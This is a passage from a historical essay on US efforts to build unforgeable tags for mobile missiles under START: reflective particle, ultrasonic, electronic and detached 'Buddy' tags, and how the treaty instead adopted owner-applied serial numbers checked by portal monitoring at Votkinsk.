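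False rejections were a more serious problem. Their rate was high, especially in extreme cold, so inspectors would too often have rejected genuine tags. One cause was that the readers were not identical. A tag scored higher when the same reader took both the original and the later images, and 20 further readings after the test confirmed this. Inspectors were unlikely to have the same reader every time over the life of a treaty. Bright sunlight also spoiled images, the head sometimes wobbled, and calibration was inconsistent.

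The batteries were also a problem because, at about −29 °C, they ran flat before the reader had warmed up enough to work. BDM improved them and repeated the cold-weather trial, but they were heavy and still did not last long. The planners gave up on them and decided that the United States should negotiate for the inspected country to supply the electricity. That would have solved the weight problem, but inspections would then have depended on the host's power supply.

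### Where to set the threshold

After the trial, engineers began to correct these faults in two of the ten systems. They steadied the head, changed how it was calibrated and revised the matching software. They also stored only the bright pixels, which cut the data from each reading by more than 90 per cent and let it fit on a floppy disk.

BDM planned further tests for 22 April 1991, partly to find out how long a reading took. Four days before they were due to begin, the Pentagon's acquisition office ordered an end to work on the system. BDM finished the changes to the two sets and obtained more readings that September and October, while it was testing a new reader. From these it worked out how high a score a tag should need in order to pass:

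| Lowest score that passes | Chance of rejecting the genuine tag | Chance of accepting a different tag |
|---|---|---|
| 20.6 | 1 in 1 million | 3.5 × 10⁻²² |
| 41.2 | 1 in 1,000 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴⁹ |

BDM chose a threshold of 20.6 because both kinds of error had to be rarer than one in a million. The choice would have mattered to diplomats because, at the pace of inspection in Fetter and Garwin's tank example, the higher threshold would have led to about four false accusations a year and the lower one to about one every 240 years.

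The figures in the last column must come from extending a curve far beyond the data, because nobody can observe an error that happens less than once in 10²¹ readings. These figures are best read as showing that the scores of matching and non-matching tags were far apart.

The rates also describe tags that differ by chance, so they do not show how often a forger trying to make two tags alike would succeed. Under the simplifying assumption that all pixels are equally bright, a score of 20.6 requires only about a fifth of the bright spots to coincide. A low threshold protects honest owners from false accusations, but it also allows cruder copies to pass.

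For this reason, inspectors were meant to check more than the score. The reader came with a video microscope, and Tolk wanted inspectors to confirm that the flakes had the right size and shape, that the reflections came from them, and that nobody had disturbed the patch. Like Fetter and Garwin, he favoured taking some tags home for laboratory study, which would also leave inspectors less to do on site.

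BDM later wrote software to help with the comparison by eye. It alternated the old and new images on a screen more than once a second, so that anything that had changed appeared to blink. Astronomers had long used the same technique to find moving objects among the stars, and Clyde Tombaugh used it to discover Pluto. Hill and colleagues considered it far more sensitive to small differences than the correlation score, but it took about two minutes to set up, and BDM had not tested it under field conditions.

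### The second version

Sandia kept improving the tag after the trial of November 1990. The new version, RPT-2, still used hematite flakes but held them in an equal blend of two polymers instead of a single acrylic. It was easier to apply, hardened faster, gave brighter reflections and was harder to tamper with.

BDM tested RPT-2 from 20 to 29 April 1992, together with a new reader that could also read several kinds of seal. Its lights pointed at the centre of the tag, so they lit the patch more evenly. A 46-metre fibre-optic cable connected the reader's head to the computer, which could stay in a vehicle while one inspector climbed up to the missile and talked to a colleague through a headset.

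Hill and colleagues report that RPT-2 improved on the original. The users' complaints were mostly minor. The strap was too short to reach tags in awkward places, and the buttons were hard to find by touch. But this trial was less independent than it should have been. BDM had designed the reader and organised the trial, and the eight participants who judged the reader were BDM employees because the government's inspection agency and the armed services could not send anyone. None of the eight had worked on the reader, though, and an observer from the government's Center for Verification Research watched part of the test.

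START, by then nine months old, relied on the owner's serial numbers. The Defense Nuclear Agency put the ten original systems into storage. Two had the latest changes, and Hill and colleagues estimated that updating the others and completing the remaining tests would take about six months.

### Reflective particles in seals

BDM used the same flakes in a seal, made with a cord that inspectors could loop around an object or through a fastening. A mixture of epoxy and hematite held the two ends of the cord inside a clear plastic block. Each block had its own random pattern, so an owner could not simply cut the seal off and replace it with another. BDM estimated that each seal would cost less than $10 in mass production.

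In June 1991, BDM scored one of its own seals against three other designs, including Sandia's reflective particle tag. It assumed that inspectors would reach the missile through a porthole in its canister. The seal came first, another BDM seal second, and Sandia's tag third. The method was systematic, with 25 weighted criteria, but 11 of the 12 people who set the weights worked for BDM.

Attempts to defeat the seal provided better evidence. Idaho National Engineering Laboratory spent months trying to open it without leaving traces. In January 1993 its team brought seven seals to Albuquerque, six of which it had attacked. The organisers set aside four because the damage was too obvious to be a fair challenge. Two teams of BDM inspectors separately examined the other three, and each correctly identified which ones the laboratory had tampered with, taking at most five minutes per seal. However,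 the sample was small, and the inspectors knew that at least one of the three had probably been tampered with. An inspector checking dozens of intact seals on a routine visit might be less alert.

### Later readers

Sandia kept working on the tag for other uses, such as marking containers of nuclear material. In the version that Smartt and colleagues described in 2013, the patch sat inside a frame and had a machine-readable number across the middle. The reader locked onto the frame, which held it in the right position and kept out daylight. This reader needed four lights instead of twenty.

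The frame did not suit curved surfaces, and some owners might not let any equipment touch the object, so Smartt and colleagues were developing a reader that an inspector could hold above the tag. Sandia later patented a device that takes a rapid burst of images once it is correctly aligned (*Non-contact rapid reader system for reflective particle tags*).

Reading the tag from a distance made it easier to use but weakened its original protection against forgery. Nobody can hold a camera perfectly still, so the new reader had to tolerate small tilts and movements. This meant it would also miss small errors in the angles of a forged tag's flakes, which the older reader would have detected. To compensate, Smartt and colleagues planned to use a high-resolution camera and compare the shapes of the individual flakes, which were only about a tenth of a millimetre across in their first tests.

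## Ultrasonic, electronic and detached tags

The reflective particle tag had to survive damp and cold, inspectors had to reach it with a camera, and the missile's owner had to agree to have it attached. American laboratories worked on other tags to avoid some of these difficulties. Pacific Northwest Laboratory used a pattern already inside the missile's wall, Lawrence Livermore stored the identifier in a computer chip, and Sandia designed a tag that sat near the missile without touching it.

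### Reading the wall of a rocket motor

Many rocket motor cases are made of a composite, such as glass or graphite fibre in epoxy resin. The materials never settle in quite the same way twice, and the irregularities reflect sound. In 1989 Pacific Northwest Laboratory began work on the ultrasonic intrinsic tag, a method of recording these echoes. The tag was "intrinsic" because the pattern was part of the object itself. It could not be peeled off, and a forger would have had to reproduce the internal structure of a piece of the missile.

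An operator pressed a reader against the case. Inside the reader, motors moved two transducers over an area five centimetres square, and the transducers sent out ultrasonic pulses and picked up the echoes. A gel-like pad carried the sound into the wall, since an air gap would have blocked it. The reader recorded echoes at 10,000 points, with 256 measurements at each, and the later measurements came from deeper in the wall. Software then compared the data from one depth with the data from the same depth in the first reading. The scan took about 30 seconds and the whole procedure about ten minutes.

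BDM, the contractor that had tested the reflective particle tag, tried the method between June and September 1991 on pieces of glass-fibre and graphite composite from a missile-motor manufacturer, each about 30 centimetres square. Nine trials examined factors such as the operator, the reader's position, temperature and humidity. Hill and colleagues report that each sample appeared to have a unique pattern and that the system was unlikely to misidentify one sample as another.

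As with the reflective particle tag, false rejections were the main problem. In some trials, repeat readings of the same sample matched so poorly that their scores overlapped with those of different samples. The results depended on who operated the reader and how accurately that person repositioned it. A small shift mattered more on glass fibre than on graphite, so every material would have needed its own tests. BDM also didn't know whether the patterns would stay the same over years of heat, cold and handling.

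Ultrasonic readings were also difficult to take on American missiles because cork or a similar protective layer covered most of their composite surfaces and absorbed the sound. The owner would have had to expose a patch of the case for inspectors, which would have been especially awkward inside a canister.

### Conflicting accounts of the ultrasonic tag

Fuller, who managed the tag research from 1990 to 1992, wrote in 2006 that a government working group had accepted two technologies for START, the improved reflective particle tag and the ultrasonic tag. He added that the Pentagon and its inspection agency had readied both for deployment.

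Hill and colleagues describe a different outcome for the ultrasonic tag. On 1 October 1991, Hal Undem of Pacific Northwest wrote to Fuller recommending a "temporary hold, or even archival" of the work on field equipment. The Defense Nuclear Agency then decided not to build an industrial version, and the laboratory stored its prototype.

The second account is more convincing about the equipment. Hill and colleagues wrote within three years of the decision and gave dates and documents, while Fuller summarised six years of work in slides long afterwards. His statement that the Pentagon had multiple copies made fits the reflective particle tag, of which there were ten sets. The working group may well have approved the ultrasonic method in principle, but that would not have given inspectors a reader they could use in the field.

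The laboratory's own history also supports this reading. In *Ultrasonic Intrinsic Tagging for Nuclear Disarmament*, Good, Simpkins and colleagues (2003) list successful demonstrations in 1991 on an inert American MX missile stage and an inert SS-20 provided by the Soviet Union, and describe the equipment as a prototype for evaluation. But the Defense Nuclear Agency later paid for a version that could read metal, which the laboratory demonstrated on an inert cruise missile in March 1993. This continuing work may be why Fuller remembered the technology as further advanced than it was.

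### A blind test on dummy bombs

The laboratory sent a later version to a Russian nuclear institute in Obninsk in 1998, for possible use in monitoring nuclear material. In September 2002, the laboratory tested another version at Pantex, the American nuclear weapons plant in Texas, on five dummy B61 bombs, which contained no explosives or nuclear material. The operator took two readings of each dummy. Someone then covered the label on one of them, and the operator had to identify it from new readings.

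The software scored the difference between two readings, with 0 meaning identical and about 1 meaning unrelated, and counted any score below 0.6 as a match. In the first trial the operator picked the right dummy, but only two of the four comparisons with its earlier readings matched. The others scored 0.62 and 0.70, so an inspector relying on either would have rejected a genuine bomb. The operator also had a rough idea of where the chosen dummy stood in the row.

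The next day, Pantex staff moved a dummy out of sight of the others before the operator saw it. This time all ten comparisons were correct. The two with the right dummy scored 0.31 and 0.47, and the other eight scored above 0.96.

Good and colleagues concluded that the system could identify a weapon with high confidence. Ten correct comparisons support this conclusion, but they are too few to show an error rate as low as one in a million, the standard BDM had used for the reflective particle tag. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would have removed the first day's errors, but that figure was chosen after the results were known. Genuine matches normally scored about 0.1, and the team could not explain why their scores were so much worse at Pantex.

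The team built a metal frame that fitted against the bomb's lifting lugs and returned the reader to within half a millimetre of its earlier position. The frame did not fit a sixth dummy, which had a slightly different shape, so a treaty covering several kinds of weapon would need several frames.

This method leaves nothing on the weapon, but the owner still has to let inspectors touch it. The reader required a water-based gel on the surface, and Good and colleagues thought the method would need a fluid that met electrical safety rules before anyone would seriously consider it for monitoring weapons. Researchers at the laboratory have since applied a related technique to electronics. *Laser Based Ultrasound for Verification of Circuit Card Assemblies* (Good, Glass and colleagues, 2024) proposes using features inside a circuit card to check that equipment is authentic.

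### Livermore's Cornerstone chip

Unlike an optical or ultrasonic reading, the number an electronic tag returns is either right or wrong. Some commercial readers were no bigger than a small torch, and some tags could be read by radio, so an inspector did not have to touch them.

Lawrence Livermore's design, Cornerstone, combined three functions in one device:

- **Identity.** A small microprocessor held a number that belonged to one missile.
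- **Encryption.** The chip enciphered its data three times with the Data Encryption Standard, a widely known cipher, to stop anyone from reading the number and loading it into a second chip.
- **Movement sensing.** The chip sat over a piece of metal bonded to the missile. A sensor measured the electrical capacitance between them, which changes with their relative position, and could detect a shift of less than a hundredth of a millimetre.

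The movement sensor was necessary because an electronic number is not inherently tied to a particular missile. Unlike a reflective particle tag, a chip might come away intact in its package and work just as well elsewhere. BDM found the same weakness in commercial devices. One chip had a password with 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, which would take billions of years to guess at 100 attempts a second, but a cheater could move the whole chip without knowing the password. Manufacturers told BDM that too few customers wanted protection against this to justify adding it.

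Cornerstone had no battery, so inspectors did not have to replace one, but without power its chip could not record when somebody had disturbed it. A battery would have made the tag more secure, but it would also have made the missile's owner more uneasy, because the missile would then have carried a foreign device that was always on.

### Why owners distrusted electronic tags

According to Hill and colleagues, intelligence agencies feared that electronic tags could secretly gather data, a concern beyond those that applied to any attached tag. A chip with a memory might record more than its number, and one with a radio might transmit the information.

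An owner can confirm that a patch of plastic and flakes is harmless much more easily than that a chip is, because checking the chip would require understanding all its circuits and software. Some of Cornerstone's security features would have made this harder. Livermore had developed coatings to protect the chip from physical examination, which would have hindered an honest owner as well as a forger. If only the inspectors could decipher the chip's replies, the owner could not confirm that they contained only the number.

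The inspecting country also had doubts about electronic tags. Hill and colleagues report that there was too little confidence, by START's very high standards, that nobody could fool them. Fuller nevertheless counted battery-powered electronic devices among the most secure approaches, together with patterns buried inside an object.

BDM began to assess Cornerstone in October 1991, about three months after START was signed. Livermore had designed the chip by then but had not put it into production, so BDM was judging a concept when it concluded that the chip could support many kinds of tagging. Los Alamos National Laboratory had spent 18 months looking for ways to defeat the tag, but BDM did not have access to its findings. BDM saw the best prospects for electronic tags in chemical weapons agreements, where there were far more items to track and each mattered less, and in tracking warheads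 on their way to dismantlement.

### Other concepts

BDM also assessed several methods that used light, vibration or microwaves. Some officials in Washington initially preferred Livermore's STAR seal to the reflective particle tag because they thought it less intrusive. Hill and colleagues report these results:

| Concept and laboratory | Source of the unique pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STAR fibre-optic seal, Livermore | Light passing at random between nine glass fibres | Faulty connectors and a faulty scanner left too few readings to judge it |
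| Python fibre-optic seal, Sandia | Random cuts in a bundle of 64 plastic fibres | Looked feasible, but Sandia had not yet built a working prototype |
| Acoustic resonance, Los Alamos | Natural vibrations of a missile or one of its stages | Readings changed when operators replaced the sensors, and could not reliably identify individual missiles |
| Nonlinear junction tag, Idaho | Microwave signals returned by a network of diodes | Readings changed with temperature, and a cheater could move the tag on its ceramic backing |

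The acoustic method had the most extensive field trial. In July 1992 BDM and Los Alamos collected more than 1,000 data sets from 16 Minuteman missiles and missile stages at an air force base in Utah. Repeated readings agreed well as long as nobody touched the equipment.

### A tag beside the missile

Unlike these methods, Sandia's Buddy Tag required no access to the missile or to anything fastened to it. The tag was a battery-powered box, about the size of a briefcase in the original plan, that the owner only had to keep at the same site as the missile. Jordan described the idea in 1991. As with attached tags, the inspecting country would supply one for each permitted missile. During an inspection, the host would have to produce one for every missile present.

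DeLand and colleagues later illustrated the method with a country that declares 50 warheads but has 60, stored at two sites. Suppose that each site has 30 warheads and 25 tags. An inspection would go as follows:

1. The inspecting country announces a visit to one site. The host must stop all movements in and out, as it would with attached tags, but here the rule covers the tags as well as the warheads.
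2. The inspectors count 30 warheads and ask for 30 tags. The host has only 25.
3. The inspectors check that each tag is genuine, that nobody has opened it, and that it has not moved since the announcement.

The movement check prevents the host from bringing five tags over from the other site. The host cannot use an ordinary tag for two weapons because it is stuck to one of them, and cannot use a Buddy Tag at two sites during the same inspection because it has to stay still. The host could keep 30 tags at one site in advance, but the other would then be ten short, and the host would have to guess which site the inspectors would choose.

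A Buddy Tag does not belong to any particular weapon, so inspectors cannot use it to follow one missile. The host could keep all the tags in a shielded room and let inspectors compare the number of tags with the number of missiles. DeLand and colleagues pointed out that the tags would also help an honest host if inspectors found warheads at an unexpected place, such as a maintenance site, because an equal number of tags would show that the warheads belonged to the permitted stock.

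If missiles can travel without their tags, a photograph of an untagged missile on a road doesn't prove a violation the way it would under Fetter and Garwin's scheme. Sampling also becomes harder. A host with 440 tanks but only 400 loose tags could easily produce 40 tags for any 40 tanks the inspectors picked. The inspectors would have to count everything at the site, or make the host assign each tag to a particular item or storeroom before they chose their sample. A reviewer of the later version of the Buddy Tag recommended the second approach.

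### Telling a theft from a passing truck

The Buddy Tag had to detect careful attempts to move it but not raise an alarm whenever a truck went by. Sandia's prototype contained three accelerometers at right angles to one another. Software converted their readings into an estimate of movement and kept only changes that took between about one second and 100 seconds. This removed the constant effect of gravity, slow drift caused by temperature, and most rapid vibrations. The software then combined the three directions into a single signal and raised an alarm if that signal passed a set level.

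Jordan reported that the system could detect an acceleration of ten millionths of gravity. Sandia ran a loaded truck weighing about 27 tonnes over a speed bump 1.2 metres from the sensor, and recorded a locomotive passing at 72 kilometres an hour less than four metres away. In both cases, the signal from that acceleration was clearly larger than the disturbance. Military aircraft overhead had little effect. A strong earthquake might set off an alarm, but other instruments could confirm that the earthquake had happened.

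Jordan thought that even a government could not move the tag gently enough to escape detection. This depends on how rough real journeys are. If a vehicle accelerated steadily for half of a period *t* and braked steadily for the other half, it would travel

distance = *at*² / 4

where *a* is the acceleration. At ten millionths of gravity, it could cover about 180 kilometres in 24 hours without going faster than about 15 kilometres an hour. The filter would ignore such a slow change. But a real truck or train jolts, tilts and turns, and any of these would disturb the sensors. The prototype gave good evidence that the tag could ignore traffic. Sandia had still to finish the other parts of the tag and let a hostile team try to defeat it.

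### The Princeton and Sandia prototype

Princeton University and Sandia revived the idea in 2015 with $150,000 from the State Department, this time for nuclear warheads, since owners might object even more strongly to attaching a tag to a warhead than to a missile. The initial specification, *Buddy Tag CONOPS and Requirements* (Brotz, DeLand and colleagues, 2015), required the tag to report any movement of more than one metre and to ignore movements below 75 centimetres.

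The prototype used a motion sensor that cost $8,600 and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. A green light meant that the tag had stayed still for the required period, a yellow light that the period was not yet over, and a red light that the tag had moved. The team planned to put a reflective particle tag, Sandia's tag for missiles, on the box so that inspectors could recognise it.

Distance was a poor basis for the test because the software had to integrate the acceleration readings twice to calculate it, which made small errors grow quickly. An uncorrected error of two millionths of gravity, the smallest step the sensor could register, would become an error of about 70 kilometres after a day. The team reduced this problem by starting the calculation only when the tag sensed a disturbance. Reviewers also warned that a host might move the tag a little, turn it, and move it again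 so that the measured movements cancelled out. DeLand and colleagues moved back towards limits on acceleration, which the original design had used.

Jordan, who reviewed the new version, suggested that the host switch on the tags only after an inspection is announced. The tags would then collect no data between visits and use much less power. But the host would have to switch them on by a strict deadline, or it could bring in tags from elsewhere first.

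*Development and Demonstration of a Buddy-Tag Prototype* (Glaser, DeLand and colleagues, 2017) describes a complete version with an enclosure and tests in noisy conditions. *Verifying Deep Reductions in the Nuclear Arsenals*, a 2020 journal article, covers another motion detector and extensive indoor and outdoor measurements. This version used a simpler controller and an accelerometer free of export controls, which would make the design easier to share with other countries. These projects tested the tag as a piece of equipment, and the 2017 report listed a practice inspection with several tags and a study of ways to defeat them as future work.

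### Remaining objections

A host would no longer have to attach anything to its weapons, but inspections would still disrupt its work. Warheads are much smaller than missiles, so a site might have to stop most of its traffic and operations to show that none were leaving. Inspectors would also want to look in any room large enough to hold a warhead, which could mean searching most of the buildings. A host that had readily let inspectors search missile sheds might refuse these wider searches.

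Some legitimate movements would look suspicious. If a truck was carrying a warhead and its tag to the site when the other side announced an inspection, the tag would show on arrival that it had been moved. The host could ask for an exception, but the inspectors would then have to decide whether the truck had really been on its way.

The host would also have to trust the tag, which was a foreign electronic device at a nuclear weapons site, although it had no radio and could stay off between inspections. DeLand and colleagues left open how the host would confirm that the tag recorded only what the treaty required, and how inspectors would confirm that it still worked properly after years in the host's possession.

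Reviewers repeatedly raised a more basic objection from the inspecting country's side. A host could replace real warheads with dummies, present the right number of tags, and hide the real warheads elsewhere. The host would face the usual burdens of keeping a secret stock, but inspectors could detect the dummies themselves only by sealing the containers or measuring a random sample of warheads. DeLand and colleagues acknowledged that such measurements would reduce the privacy that had made the detached tag attractive.

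## How START dropped the special tags and adopted the owner's numbers

Under START, each side put ordinary production numbers on its own mobile missiles, and the other side's inspectors read them. The treaty used none of these special tags, although the American government had spent about $30 million over six years on tags that it hoped nobody could copy or move. Fuller, who represented the Department of Energy in the debate, can offer only possible reasons why the government gave them up.

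### Who judged the tags

Under President George H. W. Bush, a small committee called the Ungroup brought together officials from the agencies that dealt with START. Fuller recalls that its members could work together while still defending their agencies' interests, and that their influence came from a presidential adviser. The adviser was probably Kanter, who referred to "my Ungroup" in the September 1990 *Memorandum From Arnold Kanter of the National Security Council Staff*.

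The Ungroup set up a working group on verification technology and put the Pentagon in charge. The working group met every month and discussed almost nothing but tags, and members of the Ungroup often attended. American negotiators would consider a laboratory's tag only if the working group approved it.

The laboratories' own advisory group ran from 1988 to 1992 and included seven Department of Energy laboratories. Dye, a Livermore scientist, led it first, followed by Fuller. The group usually asked one laboratory to develop a tag and another to defeat it. Argonne National Laboratory, for example, attacked Pacific Northwest's ultrasonic tag. This arrangement made sense because Livermore had defeated Sandia's first reflective particle tag "on the sly" for the military's Joint Staff. Fuller thinks the embarrassment and pressure from the Ungroup probably explain why money became plentiful afterwards.

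The laboratories assumed that a cheating government would have great technical skill and an unlimited budget, and that no inspector would be present to stop it. They also assumed that it would know exactly how each tag worked, which was a stricter assumption than that of Fetter and Garwin, who had relied partly on secret features. But the laboratories had begun with few formal criteria, and only later tried to quantify how well a tag resisted tampering.

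Officials in Washington also wanted to know whether inspectors without scientific training could apply and read a tag, what it might do to the missile, and whether it would cause trouble for American intelligence. Fuller complains that the scientists' target "was not always static", and that the agencies were protecting interests the scientists often could not see. The Pentagon could therefore reject a tag that had passed every laboratory test.

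### What the tags were meant to enforce

According to a Reagan-era paper in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XI, START I*, tagging, portal monitoring and suspect-site inspections were all mainly meant to help enforce limits on non-deployed missiles. Suspect-site inspections are short-notice visits to places where secret work might be going on. Satellites could not count missiles in storage, so the case for tags depended on how many kinds of stored missile the treaty would limit. Over the years, the American proposal covered progressively fewer kinds.

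In 1982 President Reagan decided to seek a limit on all non-deployed ICBMs and SLBMs. In August 1988 he dropped SLBMs and the older silo-based ICBMs from the proposal. *Memorandum From Richard Davis of the National Security Council Staff* (Davis, 1989) described the disagreement that remained in June 1989. The Pentagon's civilian leaders wanted to bring most ICBMs back under the limit, because the Soviet Union could use stored missiles to reload its launchers. The State Department wanted a narrower limit. The Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred no limit, because they were concerned about the cost to the United States and not about Soviet reloads.

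The American practice was to build missiles at the cheapest rate and store the extras for later years. A low ceiling on stored missiles would have forced factories to work more slowly, and Congress had already shown how expensive that could be. When it stretched production of the Peacekeeper missile from 5 years to 14, the price of each one rose from $16 million to $60 million. (At that price, the whole tag programme cost half as much as one Peacekeeper.)

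The papers with Davis's memorandum also record doubts about the tags. After years of study, officials had found no accurate way to monitor stocks of non-deployed missiles, and it was "not yet certain an acceptable tagging regime can be devised". Some thought a limit on stored missiles would mean little if inspectors could not tag them. Others replied that tags would help distinguish legal missiles from illegal ones, but that the United States would have other ways to check the limit.

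In a joint statement of 1 June 1990, Bush and Gorbachev agreed to limit non-deployed ICBMs for mobile launchers and to identify mobile ICBMs with "unique identifiers, or tags" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). The statement left open who would make the identifiers and how hard they would be to copy. Tags had begun as a way to control most of the missiles that either side might store. They were now needed only for mobile ICBMs, and the presidents had also agreed to station monitors at the factories that made those missiles.

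### Possible reasons for dropping them

Fuller recalls that the working group accepted two of the tags. He finds it plausible that one or both governments then judged them too complicated or too intrusive, and also that "US political expediency ruled the day". These are informed guesses, because he admits he did not know what strategy the agencies were following.

The field trials make it believable that START dropped the special tags because they were too complex. To check one patch on one missile, inspectors would have needed heated cases, electricity from the host and a reader they could place to within a millimetre.

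Intrusiveness mattered to the Americans at least as much as to the Soviets, because a treaty would have put the same tags on American missiles. The Reagan-era paper already mentioned the cost of these measures and their effect on American forces. The Joint Chiefs had little reason to accept a foreign device on their missiles for the sake of a limit they did not want. Another worry was that tags could make mobile missiles easier to attack. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records the American negotiator Paul Nitze telling his Soviet counterparts that the features that helped a mobile missile survive also made it hard to verify, and that a verification scheme should not take away too much of that protection. This concern would have ruled out some radio tags, but it is a weak argument against a patch of plastic and flakes that inspectors read by hand.

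Fuller's brief notes on intelligence list "insights" from the National Security Agency, a White House meeting about weaknesses in the technology, and "sensitivities connected to in-service devices". The last phrase may mean that the research had exposed flaws in seals or locks the government was already using. The laboratories classified much of their work as secret, especially the methods for defeating tags. This secrecy would have been awkward in a negotiation where the other side was entitled to a full explanation of anything attached to its missiles.

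The evidence for political haste is better, though most of it comes from the last weeks of the talks. In July 1988 the American delegation's instructions, now at the Reagan Library, ruled out negotiating against an artificial deadline. But in a September 1990 memorandum, Kanter told Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, that asking for more analysis would "virtually guarantee" that START drifted into the next year. He added that the government had still not settled its position on tagging, portal monitoring or the size of the limit on non-deployed missiles, and that the Ungroup needed to do better at narrowing the issues. In December the State Department told the negotiators to expect a signing summit in February (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation*, 1990).

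The two governments put that summit off, and the talks ran on into July. About 100 issues were still open in the middle of June, according to the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny*, part of the memoir of a former chief negotiator who disliked the final terms. In another part, the Corps' *Engineer Memoirs*, Rowny recalls that in July 1991 Bush told Gorbachev he wanted to finish START in a hurry and revealed the American bottom line on each major issue. With two weeks to go, the American delegation complained in the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* that two key Soviet negotiators had not come back and the rest had no new instructions.

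This rush probably came too late to explain the loss of the tags. Hill and colleagues report that the Defense Nuclear Agency was still expanding its tagging contract in March 1991. The Pentagon ordered work on the reflective particle tag to stop on 18 April. If the order reflected a decision about the treaty, someone made that decision between September 1990 and April 1991, when the pressure to finish was already strong but Bush had not yet offered his final concessions. Fuller dates the working group's acceptance of the tags to 1991 or 1992, so the group may have approved them after the Pentagon stopped the work.

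Congress put competing pressures on the administration, one favouring better tags and the other a quicker treaty. In June 1989 Ronald Lehman, the head of the US arms control agency, told the press that the administration did not want a treaty "dead on arrival on Capitol Hill", the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. to Emphasize Verification Measures at New Missile Talks in Geneva*. Senators suspected the Soviet Union of cheating on the INF Treaty, and strong verification was a way to reassure them. But in February 1990 two leading senators, John Warner and Sam Nunn, warned Bush that Congress would not keep paying for new strategic weapons without a breakthrough in arms control. State Department historians link this warning to a proposal Bush made to Gorbachev a month later.

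Fuller does not make clear whether the Soviet government ever rejected the tags. Its negotiators certainly tried to limit access to mobile missiles. In 1991 they proposed that inspectors could enter only one fixed structure in each area where road-mobile missiles were based. Brooks (1991), in *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, reported that he had refused, partly because this would have given inspectors fewer rights than they had under the INF Treaty. In July the two sides were still arguing about the right to look into empty launch canisters, according to another State Department telegram. The Soviet government did accept twelve kinds of inspection and American monitors at its factories, but Soviet officers may well have objected to letting Americans bond a device to a missile.

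START most likely dropped the tags because their benefits no longer outweighed their drawbacks. Tags were most useful for a treaty that limited many kinds of stored missile. Once the limit on stored missiles covered only mobile ICBMs, monitors at the factory gates could serve much of the same purpose without attaching anything to American missiles. This is an inference from the order of events, and none of the officials gives it as the reason.

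### The rules in Annex 6

Annex 6 to START's Inspection Protocol, published by the U.S. Department of State, sets out the system that replaced the tags in two pages. It applies only to ICBMs for mobile launchers, so silo-based ICBMs, SLBMs and bombers needed no numbers. Since the United States never deployed a mobile ICBM, the rules mainly affected Soviet missiles.

Where the owner put the number depended on how it stored the missile and when the missile left the factory:

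| Missile | Where the owner put the number | Where inspectors read it |
|---|---|---|
| In a canister, built before the treaty was signed | Canister | Canister |
| In a canister, leaving the factory after signature | Canister and first stage | Canister, and the first stage if it was visible |
| Without a canister, or in separate stages | First stage | First stage |

For the newer missiles in canisters, the owner had to declare which canister number went with which first-stage number, and these numbers "may not be changed". The annex has no such sentence about the canisters of older missiles, although every number had to be non-repeating.

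Two of the rules show how far the negotiators had moved from the laboratories' ideas. The escort, who worked for the inspected side, chose where inspectors read the number from, as long as they could read it accurately there. And although the laboratories had tried for years to make an identifier that nobody could duplicate, Annex 6 required the owner to put a duplicate of the number where inspectors could see it if the original was out of sight.

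Fuller thinks the negotiators "skirted" the issue of how to inspect the numbers. Inspectors had a right to "read the data from" the numbers, but the annex gave them no procedure for testing the paint or metal and no signature to compare with an earlier reading. They could check whether a number was on the list, but not whether it was the original.

They could read numbers on both deployed and non-deployed missiles during six activities:

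- the baseline inspections at the start of the treaty;
- inspections to check later updates to the data;
- inspections of new facilities;
- inspections after mobile launchers had dispersed from their bases for an exercise;
- inspections of conversion or elimination;
- continuous monitoring at factories.

Suspect-site inspections are not on the list. They were meant to look for secret assembly of mobile missiles, so finding a missile would probably have mattered more than reading its number.

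Short notice made the readings more useful. For a routine check of the data, the State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* required the inspecting side to announce its arrival in the country at least 16 hours ahead, but to name the site only 4 to 24 hours after landing. Brigadier General Gregory Govan, whose agency ran the American inspections, explained at a *DoD News Briefing* (1995) that the hosts then had nine hours to bring the team to the site. An owner with the wrong missiles at a base would have had less than half a day to move them after learning which site the inspectors had chosen.

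Neither government could publish the lists of numbers. The State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* includes notifications about unique identifiers among those the parties had to keep from the public. Outside researchers therefore could not use the numbers to check the inspectors' work or look for duplicates.

### Recording a missile at the factory gate

Because a missile's owner chooses the number written on it, the number alone cannot confirm the missile's identity. Through portal monitoring, the other side made its own record of when the number first appeared and which object carried it.

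American inspectors had already watched the exit of the missile plant at Votkinsk, a Russian town, for more than six years under the INF Treaty when START monitoring began there in January 1995. The plant had made the SS-20, but by then it made the SS-25, and it later made that missile's successor, the SS-27. *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a 2007 fact sheet from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, puts the number of monitors at no more than 30. They watched the plant day and night in rotations of 3 to 18 weeks.

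When a new missile was ready to leave, the two sides went through these steps:

1. The factory told the monitors the missile's number before the missile came out.
2. The monitors measured and looked at the canister.
3. They recorded the number on it.
4. The Russian government also sent the number to the United States in a formal notification.

The monitors could observe and measure every vehicle that left the plant, and look inside any large enough to hold a missile. This was as important as reading the numbers, because if they had watched only the declared missiles, the plant could have sent out extra ones in ordinary freight.

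Each number on the resulting list belonged to a canister that American monitors had seen and measured, on a known day, at the only plant that was supposed to make such missiles, so the United States did not have to rely on Moscow's word alone. If inspectors later found an SS-27 whose number was not on the list, either the monitors had missed it or it had come from somewhere else. Russia could not explain it as a clerical gap from before the treaty.

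Monitors knew less about a canister's contents under START than under the INF Treaty, because START did not let them take X-ray or similar images. INF monitoring continued at Votkinsk until 31 May 2001, but after that the START monitors had to rely on measurements and on what they could see. They could read the first-stage number only if it was visible without opening the canister. Otherwise they had to take Russia's word for which stage was in which canister.

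The early record was also incomplete. Missiles that left Votkinsk between July 1991 and January 1995 had to carry both numbers, but the START monitors were not yet there to record them. The INF monitors could have counted the missiles without recording each one's identity. Missiles from before July 1991 had no number from the factory gate.

There was hardly any record for the rail-mobile SS-24. American monitors also went to Pavlograd in Ukraine, where workers had assembled the missile, but they arrived in January 1995 and left on 31 May, when the two governments agreed to end the monitoring. In February, Govan described Pavlograd as the plant that had "formerly" made the SS-24. The monitors could help confirm that production had stopped, but they probably never saw a new missile leave.

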